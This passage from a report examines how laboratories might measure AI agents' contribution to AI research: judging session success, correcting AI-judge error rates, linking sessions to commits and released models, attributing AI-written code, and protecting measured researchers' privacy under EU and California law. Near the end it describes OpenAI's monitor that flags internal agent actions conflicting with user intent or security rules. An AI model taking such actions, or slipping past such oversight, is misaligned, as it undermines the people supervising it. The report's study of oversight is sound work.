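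OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group, a person intervened at least once. Many of these might not count as successes under Anthropic's rule, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

Measured success rates depend heavily on how success is defined, even within one dataset. In its study of the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic distinguished judged success, rated from the transcript by a model, from verified success, which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or a matching commit. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91 to 92 percent of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28 to 33 percent were verified successes. The stricter measure has its own bias, because explicit confirmation from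 the user also counts as evidence. Anthropic suggests that managers may have scored slightly higher than software engineers partly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

Conversely, METR's judge tended to count the work as successful when a user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it missed cases in which a later session undid or retried the work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 200 agent runs and found that the judges performed worst when they had to follow all of an agent's actions through a long log and decide whether the result met the instructions.

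Some sessions have no clear outcome. Anthropic left out the 7.7 percent that had no clear goal, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the invented laboratory has 600 successes, 200 failures and 200 unclear sessions. Its success rate is 75 percent if it drops the unclear ones, but the true rate could be from 60 to 80 percent. It should publish that range, or at least the number it dropped. Sessions missing from the log can matter just as much. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20 percent of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

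### Checking the judge against people

A laboratory can measure an AI judge's errors by having people label a sample of sessions. For *SWE-chat*, two researchers refined their written rules on ten sessions until they agreed on the ratings for all ten. They then rated another 90 independently and discussed their disagreements, which gave them 100 reference ratings for testing the judges.

The two people agreed only moderately about how successful a session was. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement, though they agreed better on the order of the sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The best AI judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.60 against the reference ratings. By contrast, the judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) matched people on 96 percent of 941 decisions about whether an agent had met explicit written criteria. Research sessions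 seldom come with such criteria, so a laboratory would benefit from having researchers write down what would count as success before they start.

A high agreement rate can be misleading. One judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents, agreed with a human on 77 of 100 cases. But the human had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.14.

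It is more useful to calculate two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to correct the judged success rate:

> true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people in the invented laboratory label 200 sessions, 120 as successes and 80 as failures. The judge passes 114 of the successes (95 percent) and rejects 56 of the failures (70 percent). If it passes 70 percent of all sessions in the log, the corrected success rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 62 percent. With only 80 failures in the sample, the true share of failures the judge rejects could easily be 60 or 80 percent, which would make the corrected rate 55 or 67 percent. METR had only 34 human labels,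 all time estimates, and didn't separately test how well its judge distinguished successes from failures.

The correction can also increase the error in a trend. Suppose a new model succeeds exactly as often as the old one, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge rejects only half of them. The judged rate rises from 70 to 78 percent. If the laboratory applies the old error rates, the corrected figure rises more, from 62 to 73 percent, although the true success rate has not changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind with two models that answered biology questions. Using the same error rates for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A laboratory therefore needs new human labels whenever the model doing the work changes, which at the current rate of releases means several times a year.

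Replacing the judge also makes scores harder to compare. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), five AI judges gave average scores ranging from 2.6 to 3.6 on the same measure. A laboratory that upgrades its judge should run the new one on old sessions too, so that it doesn't mistake more generous scoring for an improvement in the agent.

Anthropic doubts that human labels can serve as ground truth for Claude Code sessions, which may be too long and complex for people to grade reliably. It instead compared its classifiers with a stronger model, but two models can make the same mistakes. A laboratory studying its own staff can do better by asking the researcher who ran the session whether the result was useful.

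## Joining usage records to milestones

The agent session that produced the filter for near-duplicate pages has an entry in the usage log, and the experiment that tested the filter has an entry in the scheduler's log. To join the two entries, the laboratory needs information that appears in both. Its tools can write the same identifier into both as the work happens, which gives recorded provenance (a record of where something came from). The laboratory can instead infer the connection afterwards from who was working and when. Inference is easier to set up, but people now use agents so much that this method can link almost any experiment to AI use.

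### From session to released model

Five links connect a session to a released model:

| Link | Identifier that carries it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Session to code change | Session ID, attached to the commit | Pasted code, shared accounts, squashed commits |
| Code change to experiment configuration | Commit hash, saved with the settings | Uncommitted edits |
| Configuration to training run | Experiment ID, passed to the scheduler | Restarts, settings changed at launch |
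| Training run to adopted change | Run IDs, listed in the pull request that edits the recipe | Rewritten code, ideas that travel by conversation |
| Adopted change to released model | Recipe's commit hash, saved with the model | Changes reversed before the final run |

Git, the standard version-control software, saves edits in commits and identifies each commit by a hash, a string calculated from its contents. After each edit an agent makes, Git AI, an open-source extension that is now part of OpenAI, records which lines the agent wrote. When someone commits the code, the extension attaches a note to the commit that lists the lines the agent wrote in each session. It treats edits made by hand between agent runs as human work, so code that a researcher pastes from a chat window would presumably count as human-written.

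Researchers often tidy their commits before merging, for example by squashing several into one or rebasing them (replaying them on top of newer code). Either operation creates commits with new hashes, and notes attached to the old hashes don't transfer automatically. Git AI copies its notes to the new commits, but this is hard to get right. In a June 2026 changelog, Git AI (2026) described teams whose notes had disappeared or ended up on the wrong code after squashes and rebases, and announced fixes.

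Usage is also harder to link to milestones when agents start other agents. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used agents to write machine-checked mathematical proofs. In one run, the lead agents used 2.7 billion of the 13.7 billion tokens, and the agents they started used the rest. If the commits from such a run carried only the lead agents' session IDs, and the log did not record which agent started which, about four-fifths of the usage would not be linked to the commits.

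The next link is the experiment's configuration, the file of settings for its runs. The tracking tool should save the hash of the commit that the experiment used. If the researcher launches a run with uncommitted edits, the hash points to an older version of the code than the one that ran. The launch tool can block such runs or save the edits too.

A commit hash also identifies the whole codebase, not just the filter. If an agent once wrote the data loader that every experiment uses, a careless join will label every experiment AI-assisted. The laboratory should link an experiment only to the edits that distinguish it from its baseline.

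The scheduler gives the run a job number when it starts and a different one when it restarts after a crash. An experiment ID that stays the same through restarts links these jobs. If an agent launched the run, the job should also carry that agent's session ID, because a different agent may have written the code.

The link from a run to an adopted change is probably the weakest. The experimental filter may be a rough script that the team in charge of the main recipe rewrites from scratch. Tracing lines of code would then lead to the session that rewrote the filter and miss the one that made the discovery possible. The pull request that edits the recipe should therefore list the runs that justified the change.

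Ideas passed on in conversation leave no identifier. A researcher who hears about a filter over lunch and builds a better one has no run to cite. The laboratory can ask for the source of the idea in the pull request and accept an AI session as an answer. It should keep the original transcript of that session rather than rely on a summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to development tasks, and reports that AI-written summaries of the logs sometimes obscured how the agent had reached its decisions.

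Finally, the released model needs to carry the hash of the recipe that produced it. The laboratory should check that the filter was still on in that version of the recipe, since a team can adopt a change in March and reverse it in April. A model trained in several stages needs a hash for each stage.

If each of the five links in the chain holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 77 percent of chains are complete. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that its merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At that rate, if 1 percent of changes lost a link, 300 a day would be disconnected, too many to repair by hand. Anthropic also moved to its own version-control system, and such a migration can break older links unless the new system preserves the old identifiers.

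### Matching by person and time

If a laboratory has no record of which AI sessions contributed to an experiment, it can link the experiment to any session that the same person ran shortly before it. This method needs only names and timestamps, but the result depends heavily on the time window chosen.

Suppose that 80 percent of the invented laboratory's experiments used an agent, and that each researcher also starts an average of two unrelated sessions per eight-hour day, at random times. The chance that a window of *w* working days contains at least one unrelated session is 1 − e^(−2*w*), or 22 percent for an hour and 86 percent for a day. Suppose also that the contributing session falls within an hour of launch for 30 percent of the assisted experiments, within a day for 75 percent and within five days for 97 percent.

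| Window before launch | Unassisted experiments linked by chance | Measured AI-assisted share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 22% | 41% |
| 1 working day | 86% | 95% |
| 5 working days | Over 99% | 100% |

The one-hour window misses most of the sessions that were part of the experiment, and the longer windows pick up unrelated ones. Some window of a few hours would give the correct 80 percent, but only because the two errors happened to cancel, and they would stop cancelling as soon as people changed their habits. If researchers started twice as many unrelated sessions, the one-hour figure would rise from 41 to 54 percent, even if no more experiments used AI.

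Missing timestamps are a problem too. Lu and colleagues recovered records of 30.1 billion tokens from their main project, but more than a fifth of those tokens had no surviving date, so they could not be matched to milestones by time window.

Comparing the content also helps. For Claude Code customers, Anthropic considers only sessions that edited the same files and took place between 21 days before a merge and 2 days after it. It then compares the merged lines with what Claude wrote, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. With this extra test, a long window produces far fewer false matches. The method still misses code that sat unmerged for more than three weeks and code that a developer rewrote by more than 20 percent. Anthropic calls the results a deliberate underestimate.

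*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) takes a stricter approach. It searches the output of an agent's commands for the hash of a commit the agent created, not just mentioned, and leaves the work unlinked if the evidence is ambiguous. This is sensible for its purpose of training a model on clean examples, but each discarded case adds uncertainty to a laboratory's estimate of how much of its research used AI.

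Line matching can also confuse a line with an identical one elsewhere in the file. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked its traced lines against the actual edits and found only 0.11 percent that the next commit did not visibly change. Wrong matches are probably a smaller problem than missing sessions.

### Labels for AI-written code

Many coding agents leave a signature in the commits they make. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that list themselves as co-authors in the commit message, others that appear as the author, and others that leave no mark. These signatures are easy to search for, but they depend on settings. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Code users can replace the signature with any text, and that the default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in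 one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases. A change in such a default could be mistaken for a jump in AI use.

Software can't reliably identify agents' commits when the signatures are missing. Horikawa and colleagues hid the signatures in a collection of 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to recognise the agents' work. The best detector on the full test set found half of the agent commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged had carried an agent's signature. It relied mostly on the commit message, because agents write longer ones. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages.

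Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unsigned agent work, so the detector could be better than it looks. Its precision is also low partly because agents made only 6 percent of the commits. If they had made 80 percent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 97 percent, but the detector would still miss half of their work. Detectors can also miss work by new tools. A simpler detector trained only on other agents caught 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits.

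*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, would record code authorship in a common format. Each record identifies a file, a version of the code and a range of lines, labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link to the conversation that produced the lines. To find the origin of a line, you look up the commit that last changed it, open the record for that commit and find the range containing the line. An optional hash of the text helps track code that moves.

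The "unknown" label lets a laboratory distinguish missing evidence from human work. "Mixed" is less informative because it covers both a person who corrected one character of an agent's code and an agent that corrected one character of a person's. The standard also lets each tool decide how to handle rebases and merges, where links often break. Adoption is at an early stage. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technologies, lists support from two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode, and from Git AI.

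Agent Trace covers code but not experiments. In a Cursor forum thread, *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a user proposed keeping a separate record of each run and pointing to it from the code's trace. The standard has a field for related resources that would allow this, but the names of the resource types are free-form, so two teams could follow the standard and still be unable to join their records. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that stores file authorship together with a record of the session, which would at least strengthen the first link.

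### Anthropic's figures of 80 and 90 percent

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80 percent of the code it merged. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90 percent or more. The 80 and 90 percent figures can both be right, because they cover different code and Anthropic's attribution pipeline has gaps.

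The 80 percent figure covers only lines merged into production code, while the leaders' estimate also includes scripts and experimental code. The lines not attributed to Claude also include some that Claude wrote and some that other software generated. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 84, other software generated 10, and people typed 6. If the pipeline credits Claude with only 80 of its 84 lines, the measured share is 80 percent. Excluding the software-generated lines, Claude's actual share is 84 of 90, or 93 percent.

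Anthropic does not say what the gaps are or how many lines they affect. They may resemble those in its customer tool, which leaves out heavily rewritten code and work done through some other routes to the model, but the internal pipeline may work differently. The firmer number covers production code, which makes it less useful for linking AI use to experiments, since much of an experiment may consist of scripts that nobody merges. Neither number measures a share of experiments, because an agent could write 80 percent of a laboratory's lines by contributing to every experiment or by writing nearly all the code for a few very large ones.

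### Many sessions, many experiments

One session can contribute to several experiments, and one experiment can draw on several sessions. Suppose a $30 session produces code for three experiments, and a $10 session fixes a bug in one of them. A table that joins sessions to experiments has four rows. Counting the rows and adding up the session costs gives four experiments and $100 of AI use, when the laboratory ran three experiments with $40.

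To prevent this, the laboratory can keep three tables, one for sessions, one for experiments and one containing only the links between them. It counts each experiment once, however many links it has, and takes total spending from the table of sessions. It needs a rule for apportioning credit only if it wants to divide the $30 among the three experiments. Each link should include the evidence for it, such as a session ID, matching lines or just a time window, so that an analyst can leave out links with weak evidence. The joined tables reveal a lot about individual researchers, so the laboratory should limit access to them.

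Some software links each piece of work to only one code repository. LangWatch, which tracks what coding agents cost, assigns a turn that touches two repositories to whichever one the agent declared last. If an agent declares a shared infrastructure repository and then an experiment's repository in the same turn, LangWatch assigns the whole cost to the experiment. Work done outside any repository counts toward total usage but isn't linked to a pull request.

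Duplicate usage records cause double counting even before the join. When someone forks a session, the new copy includes the old history, so the tokens in that history can appear twice. Lu and colleagues removed the repeated history from their logs and left out one set of totals because it lacked the detail needed to find duplicates.

### Experiments that nobody can trace

The invented laboratory completed 4,000 experiments this quarter. Of these, 2,800 link to at least one agent session, 400 are known to have used none, and 800 cannot be traced. If none of the 800 used AI, the AI-assisted share is 2,800 / 4,000, or 70 percent. If all of them did, it is 3,600 / 4,000, or 90 percent. As with sessions whose outcome is unclear, the laboratory should report the whole range. The range comes from missing records rather than sampling error, so adding more experiments with the same proportion of untraceable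 ones would not narrow it.

Dropping the 800 would put the share at 87.5 percent, which assumes that they used AI as often as the others. Counting them as human work would give 70 percent, but this is the same mistake as treating an unsigned commit as human. Classifying the 400 as human work requires positive evidence, such as an editing record showing that people typed every line and a researcher's confirmation that no agent helped with the design or the analysis.

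Records seldom go missing at random. Agents wrote all the code in the main project of Lu and colleagues, but only 788 of its 2,778 commits, or 28 percent, carried an agent's name. Early on, the agents ran on the researchers' computers and committed under the researchers' accounts, and the team set up separate identities and signatures later. Anyone who counted signatures would have put the AI share at 28 percent instead of 100, and would probably have concluded that it rose during the project.

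In a frontier laboratory, the untraceable experiments probably include quick tests run from uncommitted code, where agents may be especially common. They may also include work by teams with older tools, who use agents less. The first group would raise the true share and the second would lower it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The mixture can also change. Suppose that last quarter, 1,500 of the 3,000 experiments had links, 300 were known to have used no AI, and 1,200 were untraceable. The linked share then rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the true share could have been anywhere from 50 to 90 percent last quarter and from 70 to 90 percent this quarter, so the rise could be entirely due to better logging.

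The laboratory can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the untraceable experiments. If 48 of 80 sampled experiments used an agent, the best estimate for all 800 is 480, which brings the total to 3,280, or 82 percent. Sampling error gives a range of about 80 to 84 percent. This works only if the investigator can settle nearly all of the 80 cases, which is easier while people still remember what they did. Errors in the existing links can also reduce the lower bound. If 5 percent of the 2,800 linked experiments did not use AI, it falls from 70 to 66.5 percent.

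Even a precise AI-assisted share would not show that AI caused the experiments to happen. Anthropic's customer tool labels a pull request as assisted if it contains a single line written with Claude Code. Under a similar rule, an experiment would count the same whether an agent built its whole filter or corrected one setting. If an agent did build the filter, the researcher might otherwise have written it in an afternoon and run the same test that week. The AI-assisted share could rise from 70 to 90 percent while the laboratory completed the same number of experiments as it would have without AI.

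## Protecting the researchers who are measured

A record that links the near-duplicate filter to its agent sessions also describes the person who built the filter. Its timestamps show that person's working hours, including a session at 11 p.m. on a Sunday. If the laboratory counts failed experiments, as it should, the record also includes the ideas the researcher gave up on. The transcripts contain mistakes, and perhaps a question about a visa or a medical symptom. Dividing adopted changes by dollars of model time gives an apparent productivity figure, which might look authoritative in a pay review even if the researcher had taken on a harder problem.

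Models can also infer things about users that nobody wrote down. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model infer users' occupations, which worked in about 70 percent of sessions, and rate their expertise from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. It applied only to each task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about a programming language new to them counted as a novice. A laboratory that used this method on its own staff would label some excellent researchers as novices, and a manager who saw only the label could easily misread it.

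*As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, who warns that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. A record linking researchers' AI usage to research milestones would be an unusually detailed dossier.

### Why team averages reveal individuals

Publishing only averages can still reveal how much one person uses. Suppose five people on a team use an average of $600 of model time per person a day. One of them leaves, and the average for the other four is $400. If those four used as much as before, the person who left was using 5 × $600 − 4 × $400 = $1,400 a day. Anyone who has both averages and knows who left can work this out.

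Rounding both averages to the nearest $100 would widen the answer to between $950 and $1,850, which still shows that the leaver used far more than the others. The calculation assumes that nobody else's usage changed, so it can be wrong, but attaching a wrong figure to a named person is hardly better. Research teams are small and people often move between projects, so there would be many chances to make this calculation. In a team of two, each person can subtract their own usage from the team's total and get the other's exactly.

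Milestones make people even easier to identify. If a table shows the cost of developing the near-duplicate filter, removing the researcher's name achieves little, because their colleagues know who built it.

### Codes, group sizes and summaries

Most analyses only need to tell whether two records belong to the same person. The laboratory can therefore replace each name with a random code and have someone outside the analysis team keep the table that matches codes to names. An ordinary hash of an email address would not be enough, because anyone could hash the addresses of all 200 researchers and compare the results with the hashes in the data.

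Replacing researchers' names with codes does not reduce accuracy if the same code appears in the usage log, the scheduler's log and the version-control records. Changing the codes every quarter would add protection by preventing anyone from assembling a long history of one researcher, but it would also prevent the laboratory from comparing that researcher's work before and after they started using agents.

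The laboratory can also withhold any figure that covers fewer than, say, 20 people. If the invented laboratory's 200 researchers work in 25 teams of eight, it can't report on any single team, only on groups of three or more. The published figures may then no longer show whether AI is helping safety researchers as much as everyone else.

Even then, a group that shrinks from 21 people to 20 meets the rule both times, and subtraction works as before. Withheld categories can be recovered in a similar way. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low user frustration and 29 percent show medium frustration. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the company withholds that count. A laboratory can reduce the risk by updating a group's figures only after several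 people have joined or left, but the figures will then be out of date.

Automatic summaries let analysts study sessions without opening the transcripts. Anthropic's system for this, introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now called Anthropic Insights, works in several steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user was working on, leaving out identifying details.
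2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or users.
5. A model grades the remaining descriptions for privacy, from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

Epoch AI likened its own scheme for sorting usage logs to this system.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic ran the system on about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups, including METR. The groups received the clusters and counts but not the conversations. Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of model credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. That link reveals little about customers, since many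 unrelated people use such a project. The risk is greater inside a laboratory, where recognising a project often identifies the few people who work on it.

The test is only weak evidence that the same system would protect a laboratory's staff. Anthropic assumed the attacker was an outsider with public information, but a colleague also has private information, such as who was on holiday in July. Each pilot study also drew a new random sample, while a laboratory linking usage to milestones needs nearly every session over a long period. Anthropic would revisit its assumptions before supporting research that follows people over time. *Clio* acknowledges that its safeguards could fail together, letting personal details through several stages, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from the system's output.

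Summaries can also distort the data. Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when there is nothing to support an answer. A laboratory that asked "What mistake did the researcher make?" would be given a mistake for every session, however good the work was, so it should allow the answer "nothing notable". It also has to link sessions to experiments before summarising them, because nobody can match a cluster of 500 anonymous sessions to individual milestones afterwards.

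### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. The laboratory adds random noise to the result, so that including or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any particular output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε (epsilon) is 1. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

To publish its researchers' total daily spending, the laboratory first caps each person's figure, say at $2,000. One person can then change the total by at most $2,000. The laboratory adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides, with this scale:

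> noise scale = cap / ε = $2,000 / 1 = $2,000

The scale is also the average size of the error in the total. Dividing the total by the number of people, which the laboratory can treat as public, gives a per-person average with a typical error of $10 for 200 researchers and $400 for a team of five. Anyone who tried to calculate the leaver's $1,400 from two noisy totals would be wrong by $3,000 on average. The noise protects the leaver well but makes the team's average almost useless.

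The cap also introduces error. If usage were as uneven as at OpenAI, where the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, a $2,000 cap would lower the average for 200 people by at least $500. A $10,000 cap would reduce this error but raise the average noise from $10 to $50.

Privacy loss also accumulates when the laboratory publishes repeatedly about the same people. To keep the total ε at 1 over a year of four quarterly releases, it has to use ε = 0.25 for each, which raises the noise from $50 to $200. The laboratory could still detect a jump in average use from $600 to $1,200, but it could not reliably detect a 20 percent rise.

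The noise added for privacy may distort milestone counts less. If including or excluding any one researcher changed the quarterly total of 40 adopted changes by at most three, the noise at ε = 1 would average about three. Such a count already varies by about six through chance.

### Limits on keeping and using the data

Deleting transcripts after, say, 90 days limits the damage from a leak, but it rules out some later checks on the measurement's accuracy. A change may take longer than that to reach a released model, and the laboratory couldn't run a new AI judge on deleted sessions. A sensible compromise is to link and label sessions within the 90 days, then keep only the token counts, labels and links. Some researchers may agree to let the laboratory keep their transcripts longer. They may use AI differently from their colleagues, so their sessions would be better for comparing two judges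 than for estimating the laboratory's overall success rate.

A ban on using linked records in appraisals should make the figures more accurate, because staff who expect to be ranked by name on their usage have a reason to change how they use AI. Staff will find the ban more convincing if managers cannot open individual records and the laboratory logs anyone who opens them.

Such a ban would still permit other uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, citing The Information, describes OpenAI's security team giving news stories about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT with access to staff email and Slack messages. The model reportedly suggests possible sources of a leak by finding who had access to the information. It is unclear whether the company has caught anyone this way. A laboratory should decide in advance whether its security team can search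 linked records, and tell staff what it decides.

The laboratory could go further and give the records to an independent data holder, which would run agreed analyses and return only group figures. In Anthropic's pilot, the company kept the raw data and outsiders received the results, whereas here the employer would not have access to individual records. The links could be less accurate, because an outsider may not know that two oddly named projects are the same experiment. The data holder would have to ask staff about doubtful links without telling their managers.

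Giving the data to outsiders is also risky. According to an investigation by three universities, described by Bussewitz, some common workplace monitoring programs have passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. A laboratory's records would also contain commercially valuable research ideas, so any outsider holding them would need security nearly as strong as the laboratory's.

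### Tracking what is on the screen

Usage logs don't show how long a researcher spent reading an agent's work or thinking about a result. Chan and colleagues propose filling this gap with automated time tracking, which they call "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. An AI system would look at the researcher's screen and sort the activity into categories. These would cover both ordinary research tasks, such as debugging code or designing experiments, and direct work with AI, such as instructing an agent or reviewing its output. The laboratory would report the mean and median share of time in each category across all researchers.

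A shift from writing code to reviewing agents' code would be good evidence of automation, and time spent on review would help show how much human oversight remains. But Chan and colleagues note that the tracker would miss thinking done away from the computer and the mental effort of reviewing AI output. They also expect employees to worry about privacy. A screen can display a bank statement or a private message from a colleague who never agreed to the tracking.

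The software could reduce the risk by sorting each image on the researcher's own computer, deleting it immediately and sending only weekly totals. Nobody could then check whether it had sorted the images correctly. A less intrusive alternative is to ask people at random moments what they are doing. Asking 200 researchers five times a day for ten working days would give 10,000 answers. That would be enough to estimate the share of the laboratory's total time spent on each activity to within about a percentage point, if people answered honestly and seldom ignored the question.

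Meta's experience shows how badly screen recording can go. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, the company told staff in April 2026 that its Model Capability Initiative would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' work computers. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, which still struggled with tasks like using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson promised that Meta would not use the data in performance assessments and that safeguards would protect sensitive content, but did not explain what types of data the safeguards would exclude.

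Staff initially could not opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. That fear was plausible because Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from May. In June the company let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, which opponents considered inadequate.

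On 22 June Meta paused the whole programme after it emerged that anyone at the company could read sensitive employee data. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. The programme was still on hold two months later, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The exposure was a failure of access control, which keeping the data out of appraisals would not have prevented. Access control is at least as important for a database of linked records.

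Other companies have been less specific about what they collect. In August, Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that the company would train its Grok AI on the "sum total" of its information, including their work. He said their collective knowledge could make the AI more capable. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) found that SpaceX had not publicly explained which employee information it would use or how it would handle that information. Neither company presented its programme as a measure of research progress, but staff who have seen such programmes may reasonably ask what else a new log will be used for.

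Monitoring can also change the work it is supposed to measure. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but monitoring did increase stress. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

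In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) reported an experiment at a Chinese phone factory, where curtains that hid production lines raised output by around 10 to 15 percent. Workers had been hiding better methods from their managers, and the curtains let them experiment. Research is very different from assembling phones, but researchers who feel watched might likewise avoid risky ideas, or take half-formed questions to a personal AI account. The usage log would then miss some of the AI help that went into the laboratory's results.

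### The law in Europe and California

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a specific purpose for personal data, collect no more than that purpose needs and delete the data once it is no longer needed. A laboratory that replaces names with codes but holds the key must still follow these rules. Anonymous data is exempt. Anthropic summarises draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board as requiring that nobody can use such data to single out a person, match it to other information about them or draw a specific conclusion about them. The team averages of $600 and $400 would not meet this standard.

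An employer also needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is a poor one, because staff may not feel free to refuse. Many employers rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the workers' rights. Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice*, which covers staff in the EU, the UK and several other countries, cites this basis for many kinds of data, including staff surveys. The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and object to its use, and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

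Valerio De Stefano, a labour-law scholar at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would likely prohibit monitoring like Meta's. German courts have allowed keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and Italy bans the use of electronic monitoring to track productivity. Usage logs of token counts and running times are less intrusive than keystroke logging. Full transcripts are closer to it because they contain everything the researcher typed to the agent.

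Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before introducing technology to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would still apply if a laboratory promised not to appraise anyone. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The rule applies only at workplaces that have a works council, but laboratories with German offices can expect it to cover linked records.

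The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. An AI judge that graded named researchers for their managers would very likely qualify, while one that produced only laboratory-wide success rates has a better case for falling outside the category. Employers using a high-risk system must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, and arrange human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. Under either date, they would cover a measurement meant to run for several years.

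US law is looser. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers in broad terms. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered employees since January 2023, goes somewhat further by giving them the right to see and correct their data and, with exceptions, to have it deleted.

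California's privacy agency has also written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, employers that use it must notify people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. A laboratory that kept linked records out of such decisions would avoid these duties. It might still have to do a risk assessment, because the same rules require one for automated processing that infers employees' performance from systematic observation.

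### The case for using the records anyway

Laboratories already keep many of these logs. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews OpenAI's internal agent sessions after they end, looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or with security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. An agent that can change research code or launch training runs needs this kind of supervision. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents, although it would not be socially acceptable for humans. Where the transcripts already exist, linking them to milestones might seem to add little intrusion.

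The public also has a strong interest in knowing how much AI is accelerating AI research. A company shouldn't use staff privacy as an excuse to withhold a laboratory-wide estimate, especially when it is deciding whether it has crossed its own safety threshold.

A linked record can give every researcher a score, whereas a security reviewer may look at only a few suspicious sessions. An agent's transcript also records some of the researcher's own work, so permission to monitor the agent does not settle what an employer may infer about the researcher. The public needs to know how fast research is progressing, not who was responsible for it. Analysts need individual records to check links and compare similar researchers, but they can work with coded data in a restricted system and release only group figures. An outside auditor could check a sample of the underlying records under a confidentiality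 agreement, so that the public would not have to take the group figures on trust.

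## When using AI is required or rewarded

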